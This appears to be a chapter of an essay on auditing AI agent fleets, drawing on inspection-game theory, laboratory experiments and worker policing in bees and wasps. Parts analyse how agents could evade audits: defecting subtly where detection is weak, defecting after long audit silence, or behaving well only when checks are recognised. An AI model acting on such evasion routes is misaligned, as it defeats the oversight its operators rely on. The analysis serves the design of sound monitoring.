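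A violator can also split a theft across several strata. Bevill and colleagues analyze a uranium enrichment plant using invented but representative numbers. The violator's best plan is to take about 80% of the required amount from the enriched uranium and the rest from the depleted uranium. Inspectors have an 8.8% chance of detecting the first theft and a 2.6% chance of detecting the second, which gives them an 11.2% chance of detecting at least one. A company that audits its agents' payments, code and messages separately could have the same weakness if defectors spread a theft across all three.

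Random sampling works only if those being inspected can't tell what inspectors will examine. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport collected only about half of what they cost in fines. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets. The IAEA inspects nuclear fuel plants at short notice on random dates, and plant operators have to file records of their work in near real time. An operator of AI agents could similarly log every action first and choose afterwards which ones to audit.

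## When the risk of inspection deters defection

Audits can prevent more defections than they catch if they make agents expect to lose by defecting. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the theory of such deterrence back to the arms-control problems of the 1960s. In an inspection game, the defecting fraction f isn't fixed, because agents defect less when auditors check more, and auditors check less when there is little to find.

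### A game between agents and auditors

An agent chooses whether to defect, and an auditor who can't see that choice decides whether to examine the action. The gain g, sanction s, detection probability d and audit cost c keep their earlier meanings. The auditor also earns a reward b for each defection that an audit recognises. The table gives average payoffs.

| | Auditor examines the action | Auditor does not |
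|---|---|---|
| Agent defects | Agent: g − ds; auditor: db − c | Agent: g; auditor: 0 |
| Agent is honest | Agent: 0; auditor: −c | Agent: 0; auditor: 0 |

Suppose g = 1, s = 20, d = 0.5, c = 1 and b = 100. A defecting agent then gains 1 if nobody audits it and loses 9 on average if somebody does. An auditor gains 49 on average by examining a defection and loses 1 by examining an honest action.

Neither side can settle on a single choice. If auditors never checked, every agent would defect, and checking would become worthwhile. If they always checked, every agent would be honest, and the auditors would be wasting their money. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, has both sides choosing at random. Each side is willing to do that only if its two options pay equally well. Being honest and not auditing both pay nothing, so the other two options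 must also pay nothing on average:

agent's payoff from defecting = g − a × d × s = 0

auditor's payoff from auditing = f × d × b − c = 0

Solving these gives the equilibrium audit rate and defecting fraction:

a* = g / (ds)

f* = c / (db)

In the example, auditors examine 10% of actions and 2% of actions are defections. The formulas require ds to be larger than g, because otherwise agents defect even when they know an audit is coming, and db to be larger than c, because otherwise auditors never check.

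### Why a larger sanction may change nothing

The sanction s doesn't appear in the formula for f*. If the company doubled it, agents would at first defect less, auditors would find less and cut back, and defection would become worthwhile again once the audit rate fell below 5%. There would then be half as many audits, but the defection rate would still be 2%. Because auditors would check fewer actions, undetected defections would rise from 1.90% to 1.95% of all actions.

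| Change to the example | Audit rate a* | Defecting fraction f* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% |
| Sanction doubles to 40 | 5% | 2% |
| Gain from defecting doubles to 2 | 20% | 2% |
| Audit cost halves to 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Reward for a catch doubles to 200 | 10% | 1% |
| Detection probability rises to 0.8 | 6.25% | 1.25% |

Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, so the defecting fraction falls only if auditing takes fewer resources, becomes more accurate or brings auditors a larger reward. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) contrasts this with the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which heavier punishment does reduce crime because the risk of detection is taken as given. The paradox that heavier punishment does not reduce crime arises only when inspectors also respond to incentives.

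The effect of a fine also depends on who receives it. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) describes a version in which standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations but bonuses for compliance increase them. This prediction makes sense if the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses. A fine then raises both b and s, so f* falls, while a bonus makes auditing honest agents more expensive. In the example, paying a bonus of 1 to every agent that passes an audit would raise f* from 2% to about 4%. In the paper's experiment, fines did reduce violations.

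### Populations that learn by copying

The equilibrium assumes that both sides calculate perfectly. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) instead models citizens and inspectors who imitate their peers. Each compares its latest payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer and may copy the peer's choice if the peer did better. The larger the difference in payoffs, the more likely it is to copy.

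In infinitely large populations, this leads to endless cycles. Crime rises while few inspectors check, which makes inspection profitable. Inspection then spreads, crime falls, and inspection declines again. Over a full cycle, the average crime rate equals the equilibrium rate whatever the penalty, so the paradox remains. A heavy penalty can also make the swings wider, with nearly everyone turning to crime at the peak.

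In a finite population, these cycles end when a behaviour disappears by chance, because nobody is left to copy it. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, starting with half the citizens committing crimes and half the inspectors checking. They ran each setting 100,000 times. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was either very heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime. It was most likely to take over at penalties in between.

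A heavy penalty pushes the cycle through periods with so few criminals that chance can remove the last of them. With a light penalty, at some points in the cycle nearly all inspectors are checking, and if chance removes the last inspector who doesn't check, crime can never again have the higher payoff. But the benefit of heavy penalties depends partly on a modelling choice. The model divides every probability of switching strategy by the largest payoff difference in the game, so a huge penalty makes inspectors very slow to stop checking, which real auditors needn't be.

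The outcome is different when inspectors are extremely scarce. They then change their habits much faster than citizens do, and neither the penalty nor the gain from crime affects the outcome. It depends instead on whether crime starts above or below the equilibrium rate, c/(db) in the symbols used here. If crime starts above that rate, all the inspectors begin to check and crime disappears. If it starts below, checking leaves inspectors worse off, so they all stop and crime spreads to the whole population.

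In the example the threshold is 2%, so a fleet that started at f = 0.1% would be on the dangerous side of it. But an operator can order auditing to resume, while the model's inspectors can never take it up again once they have all stopped, so the result is better read as a warning about monitoring teams that have to justify their budgets by what they catch. Ishikawa and Fontanari also caution that their most extreme simulations had only two inspectors, too few for a clean explanation of the results.

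### Penalties in the laboratory

Real people respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Rauhut and Junker put 196 volunteers into groups of four, in which two people could steal from each other and the other two could each inspect one of them. Everyone made 30 decisions. A theft gained 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Inspectors spent 5 points on each inspection and earned 10 if it found a theft.

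According to the formulas, the heavier penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Instead it reduced both, with a stronger effect on theft. Inspectors checked more often than the theory predicts when penalties were heavy, and less often when they were light. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people have limited strategic reasoning. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, reports the same pattern and adds that people learn slowly in such games.

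The theory also predicts that higher rewards for inspectors will reduce crime without increasing inspection. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 people. Crime fell as predicted, but inspection rose. So people respond to their own incentives as well as to their opponents'.

Rewards for good behaviour can work too. In a repeated game between employers and workers, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) found that rewards and sanctions reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection. When employers could use them without inspecting, rewards worked better than sanctions.

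These results don't transfer directly to AI systems. If heavier penalties deter people because people are imperfect strategists, those penalties may deter a more strategic agent less, at least while auditors are free to inspect less.

### Fixing the audit rate in advance

The paradox disappears if auditors can't cut back. Suppose the company in the example binds itself to audit 11% of actions, and the agents know it. Defecting then has an average payoff of

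1 − 0.11 × 0.5 × 20 = −0.1

so an agent that cares about its payoff never defects. Raising the audit rate from 10% to 11% has reduced f from 2% to zero, because the auditors no longer relax when they find nothing.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a general proof of this effect, which the mathematician Michael Maschler described in 1966. Committing to exactly 10% is technically enough. The agent is then indifferent between complying and defecting, but if it defected, the inspector would just commit to a slightly higher rate. The inspected party has to be able to verify the commitment, so von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel or similar device that decides when to inspect. For software, a published rule and a random-number generator that neither side controls could make the commitment verifiable.

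Committing to an audit rate can save a company a lot of money. Suppose each undetected defection costs it 100, and an audit that recognises a defection prevents that loss. In the equilibrium without commitment, the company loses 2 per action on average. If it commits to an 11% audit rate and no agent defects, it pays only 0.11 per action, all of it for audits. But auditors paid only for catching defections would then earn nothing, so the company has to pay them for completed audits instead.

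A heavier sanction also becomes useful, because it lowers the inspection rate the company has to commit to. If s is 40, any rate above 5% is enough. But merely undoing a defection is too weak a sanction. If an agent loses only what it gained, s equals g and the required rate is 1/d, or 200% in the example.

Taken to the extreme, the same logic suggests that a company hardly needs to audit. With s at 20,000, a rate just above 0.01% would be enough. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, which studies contracts with AI providers that can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. A customer could promise an enormous payment for passing an inspection and then almost never inspect. No such contract is optimal, because promising more and inspecting less would always be cheaper. Saig and colleagues avoid this problem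 by assuming either that payments after an inspection can't exceed those without one, or that the customer can't commit to an inspection rate. They note that such a commitment can be hard to enforce.

A commitment can also fail if auditors have a fixed number of audits and agents can count them. Suppose an inspector can make one visit in two days, and a violator who gets caught loses as much as a successful one gains. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should come on the first day with a probability of one third. If the visit comes on the first day, the inspected party is honest that day and violates on the second without risk. Otherwise the visit must come on the second day, and the inspected party never violates. In general, the inspected party behaves only while some inspections remain. A company would therefore do better to give every action the same chance of an audit than to let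 its agents see when a daily quota has run out.

### When agents see no audits

A fixed audit rate deters agents only if they believe audits happen at that rate. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector is functioning or constrained. A functioning inspector can audit more often by trying harder, while a constrained one audits at a low fixed rate. The firm sees whether an audit takes place, so each period without one makes it think the inspector is more likely to be constrained. Under the model's conditions, after long enough without an audit, the firm breaks the rules even though a functioning inspector would by then be trying as hard as it could.

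Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its auditors examine 20% of actions, and otherwise expects them to examine 1%. Its average estimate of the audit rate is about 18%, well above the 10% needed to deter it. After 11 actions in a row without an audit, that estimate falls to 9.8% and defecting becomes worthwhile. Auditors who do examine 20% of actions will leave any given run of 11 unexamined about 9% of the time. This example ignores future earnings, which the firm in Lukyanov's model loses if an audit catches it defecting. A patient firm can go a very long time without an audit before defecting becomes worthwhile.

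A completed audit that finds nothing still shows the firm that the inspector can act, which may restore deterrence. It is also some evidence that the firm is complying, although the audit may have missed a violation. A list of findings doesn't distinguish a clean audit from no audit, so operators need to record clean audits as well. A long record without findings may even be a bad sign, because in Lukyanov's model, firms that keep violating are more likely to last if their inspector is constrained.

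An AI instance that starts each task with an empty context can't learn from past tasks that went unaudited. The problem is more relevant to agents that run for weeks or share notes about past tasks. Operators could let these agents see that audits have taken place, as long as the agents can't predict the next one.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agents and auditors can also adjust to each other during training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which one language model, the solver, answers questions and another, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answers. Here, a model has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, even if the model never thinks about rewards.

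The equilibrium has the same form as before, with an additional term for false alarms. If an audit always reveals the truth and an auditor loses e whenever it challenges a good answer, then

f* = (c + e) / (b + e)

With c at 1 and b at 100, f* is 1% if the penalty for false alarms, e, is 0, and 10% if e is 10. Punishing auditors for false alarms can therefore make the solver worse. Training also does not naturally settle at the equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues changed the rewards as training went on.

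They tested the idea on programming problems with two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test that it expected the program to fail or declined to challenge it. In each of the 80 training rounds, the solver trained before the auditor, and a controller chose the next set of rewards from a list of eight, favouring those that had recently given good results. The controller counted undetected wrong programs as the worst outcome and gave declining a small positive value.

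| Training method | Wrong programs as a share of all samples |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards for right and wrong answers | 60.8% |
| Fixed rewards from the controller's default set | 59.8% |
| Solver trained without an auditor | 62.2% |

The changing rewards cut wrong programs by 52% compared with the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming-contest problems, the rate was 56.75%, versus 84% for the model trained on fixed right-and-wrong rewards.

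Much of this improvement came from declining more often, and on LiveCodeBench the solver got fewer problems right than that fixed-reward model did. But the problems it declined were mostly ones it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, 99% of its programs failed, compared with 85% when they forced it to answer every problem.

The run with default rewards failed in the way the inspection game predicts. As the solver improved, the auditor had less to gain from checking, and by the 46th round it was leaving 99.7% of programs unchallenged. An uncaught wrong program earned the solver the same reward as declining to answer, so once the auditor stopped checking, the solver lost nothing by guessing.

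Agarwal and colleagues also propose a safeguard that resembles a committed audit rate. A judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest, drawn only after both models have acted. The auditor can then no longer hide errors by never flagging anything, and both models can be penalized for an error it misses. They did not test this protocol.

The evidence is preliminary because the researchers used a small model and trained each version only once. A wrong program is not necessarily a defection either, since the solver may have believed it was right. The results show that tying rewards to audits can reduce careless guessing, but stopping an agent that knowingly works against its overseers is harder.

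### Whether sanctions can move an AI system

An instance that ends with its task may not care about a sanction, and sanctions barely slowed the main offender in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town. But training can deter defection even if the instance doesn't care. If developers penalise the defections that audits catch, training makes defection rarer whenever its average reward, g − ads, is below that of honest work. The relevant audit rate is then the one during training, and developers can make the penalty as large as they like.

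Large penalties have their own problems, because auditors also punish honest actions by mistake. An appendix by Agarwal and colleagues shows that deterrence depends on the difference between the detection probability and the false-positive rate. If auditors recognise half of all defections, also flagging a quarter of honest actions doubles the audit rate needed in the example from 10% to 20%. If they flag both equally often, no penalty deters defection. A model may also learn to avoid risk by doing nothing. When the researchers trained a solver without an auditor and rewarded it for declining, it came to decline almost every problem.

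A more serious objection is that training selects against behaviour that auditors catch, which isn't the same as selecting against defection. Suppose a model can defect in an obvious way that auditors recognise half the time, or in a subtle way that they recognise 5% of the time. Both gain 1, the penalty is 20, and auditors examine 20% of actions. The average rewards are

obvious defection: 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = −1

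subtle defection: 1 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.8

Training would make obvious defection rarer and subtle defection more common. Auditors would detect fewer cases and might think the model had become honest. Even if they examined every action, subtle defection would only break even. A tenfold penalty would make it unprofitable at the original audit rate, but no penalty can deter a form of defection that auditors never recognise.

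One answer is to keep training the auditor so that it learns to recognise the solver's new tricks. The programming experiments give this some support. The researchers counted wrong programs using the benchmarks' own tests, so the improvement can't come from programs that merely fooled the auditor. But the solver was also rewarded for passing such tests during training, and much of what AI agents do has no reliable test. An auditor can't learn to recognise a trick if nobody discovers examples of it. The whole approach also depends on auditors reporting what they find, which bribed or colluding ones would not do.

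An agent that plans ahead could respond to the risk of an audit within a single run, without retraining. Auditors could stop its task or withdraw its access, which would matter if it wanted to finish. Researchers could test this by varying the audit rate across agents and measuring how often they defect. However, such an agent might behave well only where it expected an audit. Insect colonies that destroy their workers' eggs provide a longer record of whether policing reduces cheating.

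Sanctions have a clearer target when a company supplies the agents. The providers in Saig and colleagues' contracts lose money if they fail an inspection, and they still exist after the run ends. A provider can also respond by retraining its model.

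## How insect colonies keep egg-laying workers rare

In a honeybee colony with a queen, fewer than one worker in 1,000 lays eggs, and other workers eat nearly all of those eggs. Biologists call this worker policing. It removes what a worker would have gained by laying but imposes no further penalty. In the inspection game, a sanction that only undid a defection was too weak to deter anyone, yet almost no workers lay eggs where policing is strict.

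### Why workers lay eggs and others eat them

Workers in most species of ants, bees and wasps can't mate, but they have ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A honeybee worker can lay about ten eggs a day.

Egg-laying workers harm the colony because they do little else. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) cites observers of the prairie yellowjacket, a North American wasp, who never saw laying workers forage and rarely saw them feed larvae. In three wasp species, queenless colonies with laying workers produced only 50 to 75% as much as colonies of the same size with a queen.

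Biologists use relatedness to explain which insects lay eggs and which eat them. Relatedness measures how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share genes. Natural selection can favour a behaviour that leaves an animal with fewer offspring of its own if the behaviour helps enough relatives reproduce, with each relative weighted by its relatedness.

A worker is related to her own sons by 0.5 and to the queen's sons, who are her brothers, by 0.25. Her relatedness to other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen mated with. If the queen mated with only one, workers are related to each other by 0.75 and to each other's sons by 0.375. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, which lowers these figures to 0.3 and 0.15. A honeybee worker's genes therefore do best if the colony rears her own sons, next best if it rears the queen's, and worst if it rears other workers' sons,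 so she can gain both by laying eggs and by eating other workers' eggs.

### How many workers would lay without policing

Wenseleers and colleagues calculated the share of egg-laying workers at which a worker's genes do equally well whether she lays or works. *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, by Ratnieks and Wenseleers, gives a simple derivation. Suppose a large colony has a queen, e laying workers and w other workers, that the workers are related by r, and that none of them eat eggs. Then nearly all the males are workers' sons. If a worker's own son counts as 1, another worker's son and a new queen each count as r.

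If one more worker starts to lay, her sons replace a share 1/e of the males, which is a gain of (1 − r)/e. The colony also loses a share 1/w of its labour and rears correspondingly fewer males and queens, which is a loss of 2r/w. The gain and the loss are equal when

share of layers = e / (e + w) = (1 − r) / (1 + r)

Without policing, the predicted share of workers that lay eggs is 14% if the queen mates once (relatedness r = 0.75), 33% if she mates twice (r = 0.5) and 54% if she mates ten times (r = 0.3). This prediction assumes that the colony's output falls in proportion to the share of layers, so a honeybee colony without policing would lose more than half its output. Family ties limit egg-laying by workers, but they alone can't explain why fewer than one honeybee worker in 1,000 lays.

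### How strict policing has to be

Policing lowers the gain from laying but leaves the cost unchanged. To find the point at which laying no longer pays, Wenseleers and colleagues considered a colony where no worker lays and asked what happens if one starts. Their symbols are separate from those used for AI agents:

- n is the number of workers in the colony.
- q is the number of male eggs the queen lays for each egg that one laying worker lays.
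- P is the effectiveness of policing, the share of worker-laid eggs destroyed before they hatch.
- k describes how steeply output falls as more workers lay, and k = 1 means in proportion.

The layer's surviving sons replace a share (1 − P)/q of the queen's sons. Each replacement is worth 1/4 to her, the difference between 1/2 for a son and 1/4 for a brother. Because she no longer works, the colony's output falls by a share k/n. She loses that share of the males, at 1/4 each, and of the new queens, at r each. (Males count for half as much here as in the previous calculation, because they are now the queen's sons rather than workers' sons.) Laying doesn't pay if

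(1 − P)/q × 1/4 < k/n × (1/4 + r)

Solving for P gives the critical effectiveness of policing:

P = 1 − k(1 + 4r) / (n/q)

With r = 0.3, k = 1 and n/q = 100, this is 1 − 2.2/100, or 97.8%, so policing workers can miss only about one egg in 45.

Larger colonies need stricter policing because each worker does a smaller share of the work, so her relatives lose little when she stops working to lay eggs. Policing has to be 78% effective if n/q is 10, and 99.78% effective if it is 1,000. A queen who lays more eggs offsets this, since each worker-laid egg that survives policing then replaces a smaller share of hers.

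*When Resistance Is Useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) applies the same model to particular species. European hornets have about 400 workers and a queen who lays 2.5 times as many male eggs as one laying worker, which gives a threshold of 97.7%. Honeybees have 35,000 workers and a queen who lays 25 times as many male eggs as one laying worker, which gives a threshold of 99.8%. The paper calls the resulting restraint "acquiescence".

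### Policing and laying in real colonies

Honeybee policing is very strict. Only about 2% of worker-laid eggs survive to hatch, and between 0.01% and 0.1% of workers have active ovaries while the colony has a queen. When a colony loses its queen and fails to replace her, policing eventually stops, about 40% of workers lay eggs, and the workers rear a last batch of males before the colony dies.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. They estimated how effective policing was by comparing the survival of worker-laid and queen-laid eggs, or by measuring how much the workers' share of males fell between egg and adult. They counted a worker as a layer if her ovaries were active. The table shows six of the ten species.

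| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Layers with a queen | Layers without a queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87% | 12% | 12% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72% | 9.2% | 20% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

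Across all ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was stricter, with a correlation of −0.94 on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The result held when Wenseleers and Ratnieks accounted for similarities between closely related species. In colonies with a queen, the most closely related workers laid most, the opposite of what we would expect if relatedness were the main restraint. In colonies without a queen, where there was no policing, more closely related workers laid less. So relatedness does restrain workers, but policing has a much stronger effect.

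Ten species are a small sample, and the comparison can't prove that policing is why few workers lay eggs. Comparing colonies of the same species with and without a queen is a better test. After queen loss, the share of workers that laid eggs rose most in the honeybee and two wasps, whose policing was almost perfect, and hardly changed in the Saxon wasp. However, losing the queen also removes her chemical signals, and laying does less harm because the colony no longer rears new queens.

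The model predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. With linear costs, it predicts that 70% of honeybee workers will lay in a colony without a queen, about twice the observed share. The discrepancy is much larger in colonies with a queen. Honeybee policing removes 98.4% of worker-laid eggs, which is below the 99.8% threshold, and at 98.4% the model's full equation predicts that the share of workers who lay will stabilize at about 49%. The predicted share is this high because 17,000 layers would produce 11 times as many surviving male eggs as the queen, even if only 1.6% of their eggs survived.

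Sampling error is unlikely to explain this. If policing had met the threshold, only about one of the 1,340 worker-laid eggs in the largest honeybee trial would have survived, but nine did. Something else probably makes laying less worthwhile. Honeybees also attack laying workers, which Wenseleers and colleagues left out but acknowledged could reduce laying further. Each laying worker may also harm the colony more than they assumed. If each one did as much harm as about ten idle workers, the threshold would be 98.4%.

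Stingless bees provide evidence from a different kind of cheating. A female larva usually gains by becoming a queen instead of a worker, but a colony needs very few queens. In most species, workers prevent an excess of queens by giving ordinary larvae too little food to become full-sized queens. In the genus *Melipona*, however, queens and workers are the same size and grow in identical sealed cells, so workers can't control what a larva becomes. *When Resistance Is Useless* reports that 5 to 14% of *Melipona* females become queens, and adult workers kill the surplus.

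In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, an underfed larva can still become a miniature queen, but only 0.6% of females in worker cells do. Workers kill most miniature queens, so they survive 4.6% as often as normal queens, and they also lay fewer eggs. In *Melipona*, workers kill surplus queens too, but these queens remain common, perhaps because all queens look alike and those that cheated are no more likely to be killed than the others.

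### Why workers police each other

Biologists agree that policing makes laying less rewarding, but they disagree about why policing evolved. One explanation is relatedness. If a queen mates with more than two males, workers are more closely related to her sons than to other workers' sons, so eating other workers' eggs helps closer relatives. The other explanation is that policing evolved because colonies with many egg-laying workers get less work done. Whether members of a group will check each other depends on who their relatives are under the first explanation, and on how much damage cheating does under the second.

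Hammond and Keller tested the relatedness explanation in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004), using genetic data from 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. They found no significant link between a colony's family structure and the share of males that were workers' sons. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, so relatedness alone gave them no reason to police. Yet workers produced less than 10% of the males in 30 of those 43. Hammond and Keller concluded that efficiency must be an important cause.

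Ratnieks and Wenseleers reply with a larger sample, of 90 species. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of males in species whose workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, compared with 14% in the others. They accept that relatedness leaves much of the variation unexplained and that policing can have other benefits.

*Evolution of worker policing* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically that even a small effect of policing on a colony's efficiency can reverse the relatedness argument's prediction. Policing may raise efficiency by keeping workers at their jobs, or lower it because police spend energy, destroy potential offspring and sometimes eat the queen's eggs by mistake. Efficiency might therefore be highest when only some workers police. According to Olejarz and colleagues, biologists have found policing in every studied species whose queens mate with several males,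 and in about 20% of those whose queens mate once. This pattern is consistent with relatedness being one of several causes of policing.

Tests within one species would be more convincing, but few exist and their results conflict. A study of nine Saxon wasp colonies found more policing where the queen had mated several times, but a later study of the same species found no difference.

### The Cape honeybee

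Some workers escape policing. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their own queen. The most destructive case began when South African beekeepers moved bees from the south of the country to the north.

The Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, is native to the southern tip of Africa. Its workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females, which workers of other honeybees very rarely do. A Cape worker can therefore produce a line of daughters and granddaughters that are genetically almost identical to her. If she enters a colony of the African honeybee, *A. m. scutellata*, which lives further north, the hosts may rear her descendants instead of their own sisters.

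*Usurpation of African Apis mellifera scutellata colonies by parasitic Apis mellifera capensis* (Martin, Wossler and Kryger, 2002) describes two early cases of Cape bees invading African bee colonies. In 1928, beekeepers moved five Cape colonies about 1,000 km north to Pretoria. Black Cape bees soon appeared among the yellow African bees in nearby hives, and all the invaded colonies eventually died. In 1977, workers from eight Cape colonies spread to the 40 to 50 African colonies in the same apiary. Beekeepers destroyed the infested hives, but the problem persisted locally for another four years.

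In 1990, beekeepers moved about 400 Cape colonies to an area north of Pretoria where thousands of African colonies gather each year to feed on flowering aloes. They also took African colonies into the Cape region for three months to pollinate apple trees, then returned them to other parts of the country. Within two years there were widespread reports of dying colonies, and estimated losses exceeded 50,000. Genetic tests later showed that the parasitic workers in different areas were nearly identical and apparently descended from a single worker. Biologists call this lineage a "pseudo-clone".

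Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, give two reasons for the parasites' success. The parasites' ovaries become active even when the host colony has a queen, and the host workers don't destroy their eggs as they would other workers' eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers suggest that the eggs may chemically resemble a queen's. However, *Parasitic Cape honey bee workers (Apis mellifera capensis) are not given differential treatment*, by Beekman, Wossler and colleagues, reports that the African bees guarding a hive's entrance recognise the parasites as strangers and turn away any they challenge. Some parasites still get past, and beekeepers make this easier by packing open hives close together on trucks.

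Martin, Wossler and Kryger surveyed 120 infested colonies, of which 55 were already dead and empty, and studied 27 in detail. The parasites harmed their hosts mostly by not working. They made up about 22% of the bees in the colonies where the researchers measured foraging, but usually only 2.7% of the foragers. The host queen survived alongside laying parasites for more than 50 days in one colony but disappeared within about two weeks in others. With no new African workers to replace those that died, the colonies gathered less and less food. The larvae then died out while the parasites kept laying, sometimes leaving up to 50 eggs in one cell.

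Only about 11% of the parasites had fully active ovaries, although they were almost genetically identical. Those that were already laying seemed to suppress the others. When researchers introduced many young parasites into a colony at once, nearly all of them developed active ovaries.

A simulated colony of about 27,500 African workers died within 56 to 105 days under a wide range of starting conditions. With a single invading Cape bee, the parasite population took about 50 days to start growing quickly, because it needed two further generations. With 100 invaders, there was no such delay. Beekeepers' records are roughly consistent with these results, since the longest known time between the first sighting of Cape bees in a colony and the colony's death was four months.

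Host colonies have some defences. Neumann and Pirk's *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (2019) describes a 2004 experiment on four African colonies of about 3,000 bees each. The researchers gave each colony 50 young workers from the parasitic lineage, 50 ordinary Cape workers and 50 African workers from another colony. They removed the survivors after ten days and repeated the procedure 36 hours later with new bees. An average of 19.7% of the parasites disappeared each day in the first round and 39.4% in the second, which suggests that the hosts had learned to recognise the intruders.

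Cape workers need about 6.5 days before they can lay. If those daily loss rates stayed constant, about 12 of 50 parasites would last that long in the first round and 2 in the second. Two could still be enough to kill a colony, since the simulated colony died after a single parasite got in. The defence also produced false alarms. Losses of harmless African strangers were 13.8% a day in the first round and 21.3% in the second, although that increase could be due to chance. Results from small observation hives may not hold for full colonies. According to Neumann and Pirk, the lineage had spread across about 275,000 square kilometres by 2019 and was still destroying thousands of colonies a year.

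### Policing among AI agents

The bees show that checking can make cheating pointless without any punishment, provided that the checks catch nearly everything and cheating has some cost of its own. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that responds to incentives. Suppose an audit does no more than stop a defection before it takes effect. With audit rate a, detection probability d and gain g as before, and an attempt that costs the agent u in effort or lost rewards for honest work, defecting doesn't pay if

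a × d > 1 − u/g

If the effort of attempting a defection offsets 5% of the gain, auditors have to stop 95% of defections to remove the incentive. The example fleet's auditors stop 8%. If the attempt takes no effort, auditors have to stop every defection. Removing the incentive this way is therefore realistic only for actions that overseers can check almost completely, such as payments or changes to permissions. Making defection more laborious lowers the share that auditors have to stop.

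Bees can check eggs so thoroughly partly because the queen can easily replace any they destroy by mistake. In one set of honeybee trials, only 45% of queen-laid eggs survived the first day, though handling may have caused some of the losses. But a company couldn't let its auditors destroy half of its agents' honest work.

The workers' restraint in laying eggs also evolved over many generations, and Olejarz and colleagues consider it unlikely that workers respond to policing within their own lifetimes. Strict checks on deployed agents may therefore stop defections without discouraging attempts. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, for example, agents kept attempting crimes that a rule always blocked.

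Training that penalises caught defections is the closest counterpart to natural selection. But honeybee workers start laying eggs again after the queen is gone, so they evolved to hold back only under particular conditions. A model trained under strict checks might similarly learn to behave well only when it recognises signs that it is being checked.

The formula for colonies without policing doesn't apply to identical copies of a model. It predicts that no workers lay eggs when r is 1, as it is for perfect clones, but r measures a shared genetic interest in the colony's offspring. Copies of a model share weights, which gives them no stake in the company's success, and the harm from their defections falls mainly on people. Kinship can also remove the reason to police. Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002), in *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, expected little or no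 policing in the Cape bee's own colonies, because workers there are as closely related to worker-laid eggs as to the queen's. Experiments have given conflicting results, and Wenseleers and colleagues cite one from 2003 in which Cape bees did police. In any case, developers have to use training or instructions to give AI auditors a reason to check.

As with microbes, the share of cheaters alone is a poor measure of the danger. A honeybee colony of 35,000 can tolerate about 25 laying workers because policing workers recognise their eggs. In the simulation, one Cape worker among 27,500 bees, or 0.004%, was enough to kill the colony. An AI defector wouldn't multiply as Cape workers do unless its behaviour passed to other instances or later models.

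## Why copies of one model may defect together

A defector does more damage if its behaviour spreads to other running instances. Many instances can also defect at once without contact, because something they share affects them all. In either case, the average defecting fraction f poorly predicts what a fleet will do on a given day.

Suppose each of a million instances independently has a 0.1% chance of defecting on any day. The number of defectors averages 1,000 a day, with a standard deviation of about 32. Now suppose instead that a shared trigger, such as a faulty update to a tool they all use, makes every instance defect on one day in a thousand, and that all of them are honest on the other days. The average is still 1,000 a day. The table applies both cases to the earlier examples, with auditors still examining a tenth of actions and recognising 80% of the defections they examine.

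| | Independent defection | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors on a typical day | About 1,000 | None |
| Defectors on the worst day in 1,000 | About 1,100 | 1,000,000 |
| Losses from falsely closed complaints | $18,400 a day | $18.4 million about once in three years |
| Shared notes, with 2,000 corrections a day | No backlog | A backlog of over 450 days |
| Chance of losing backups within a year | Practically 100% | 31% |

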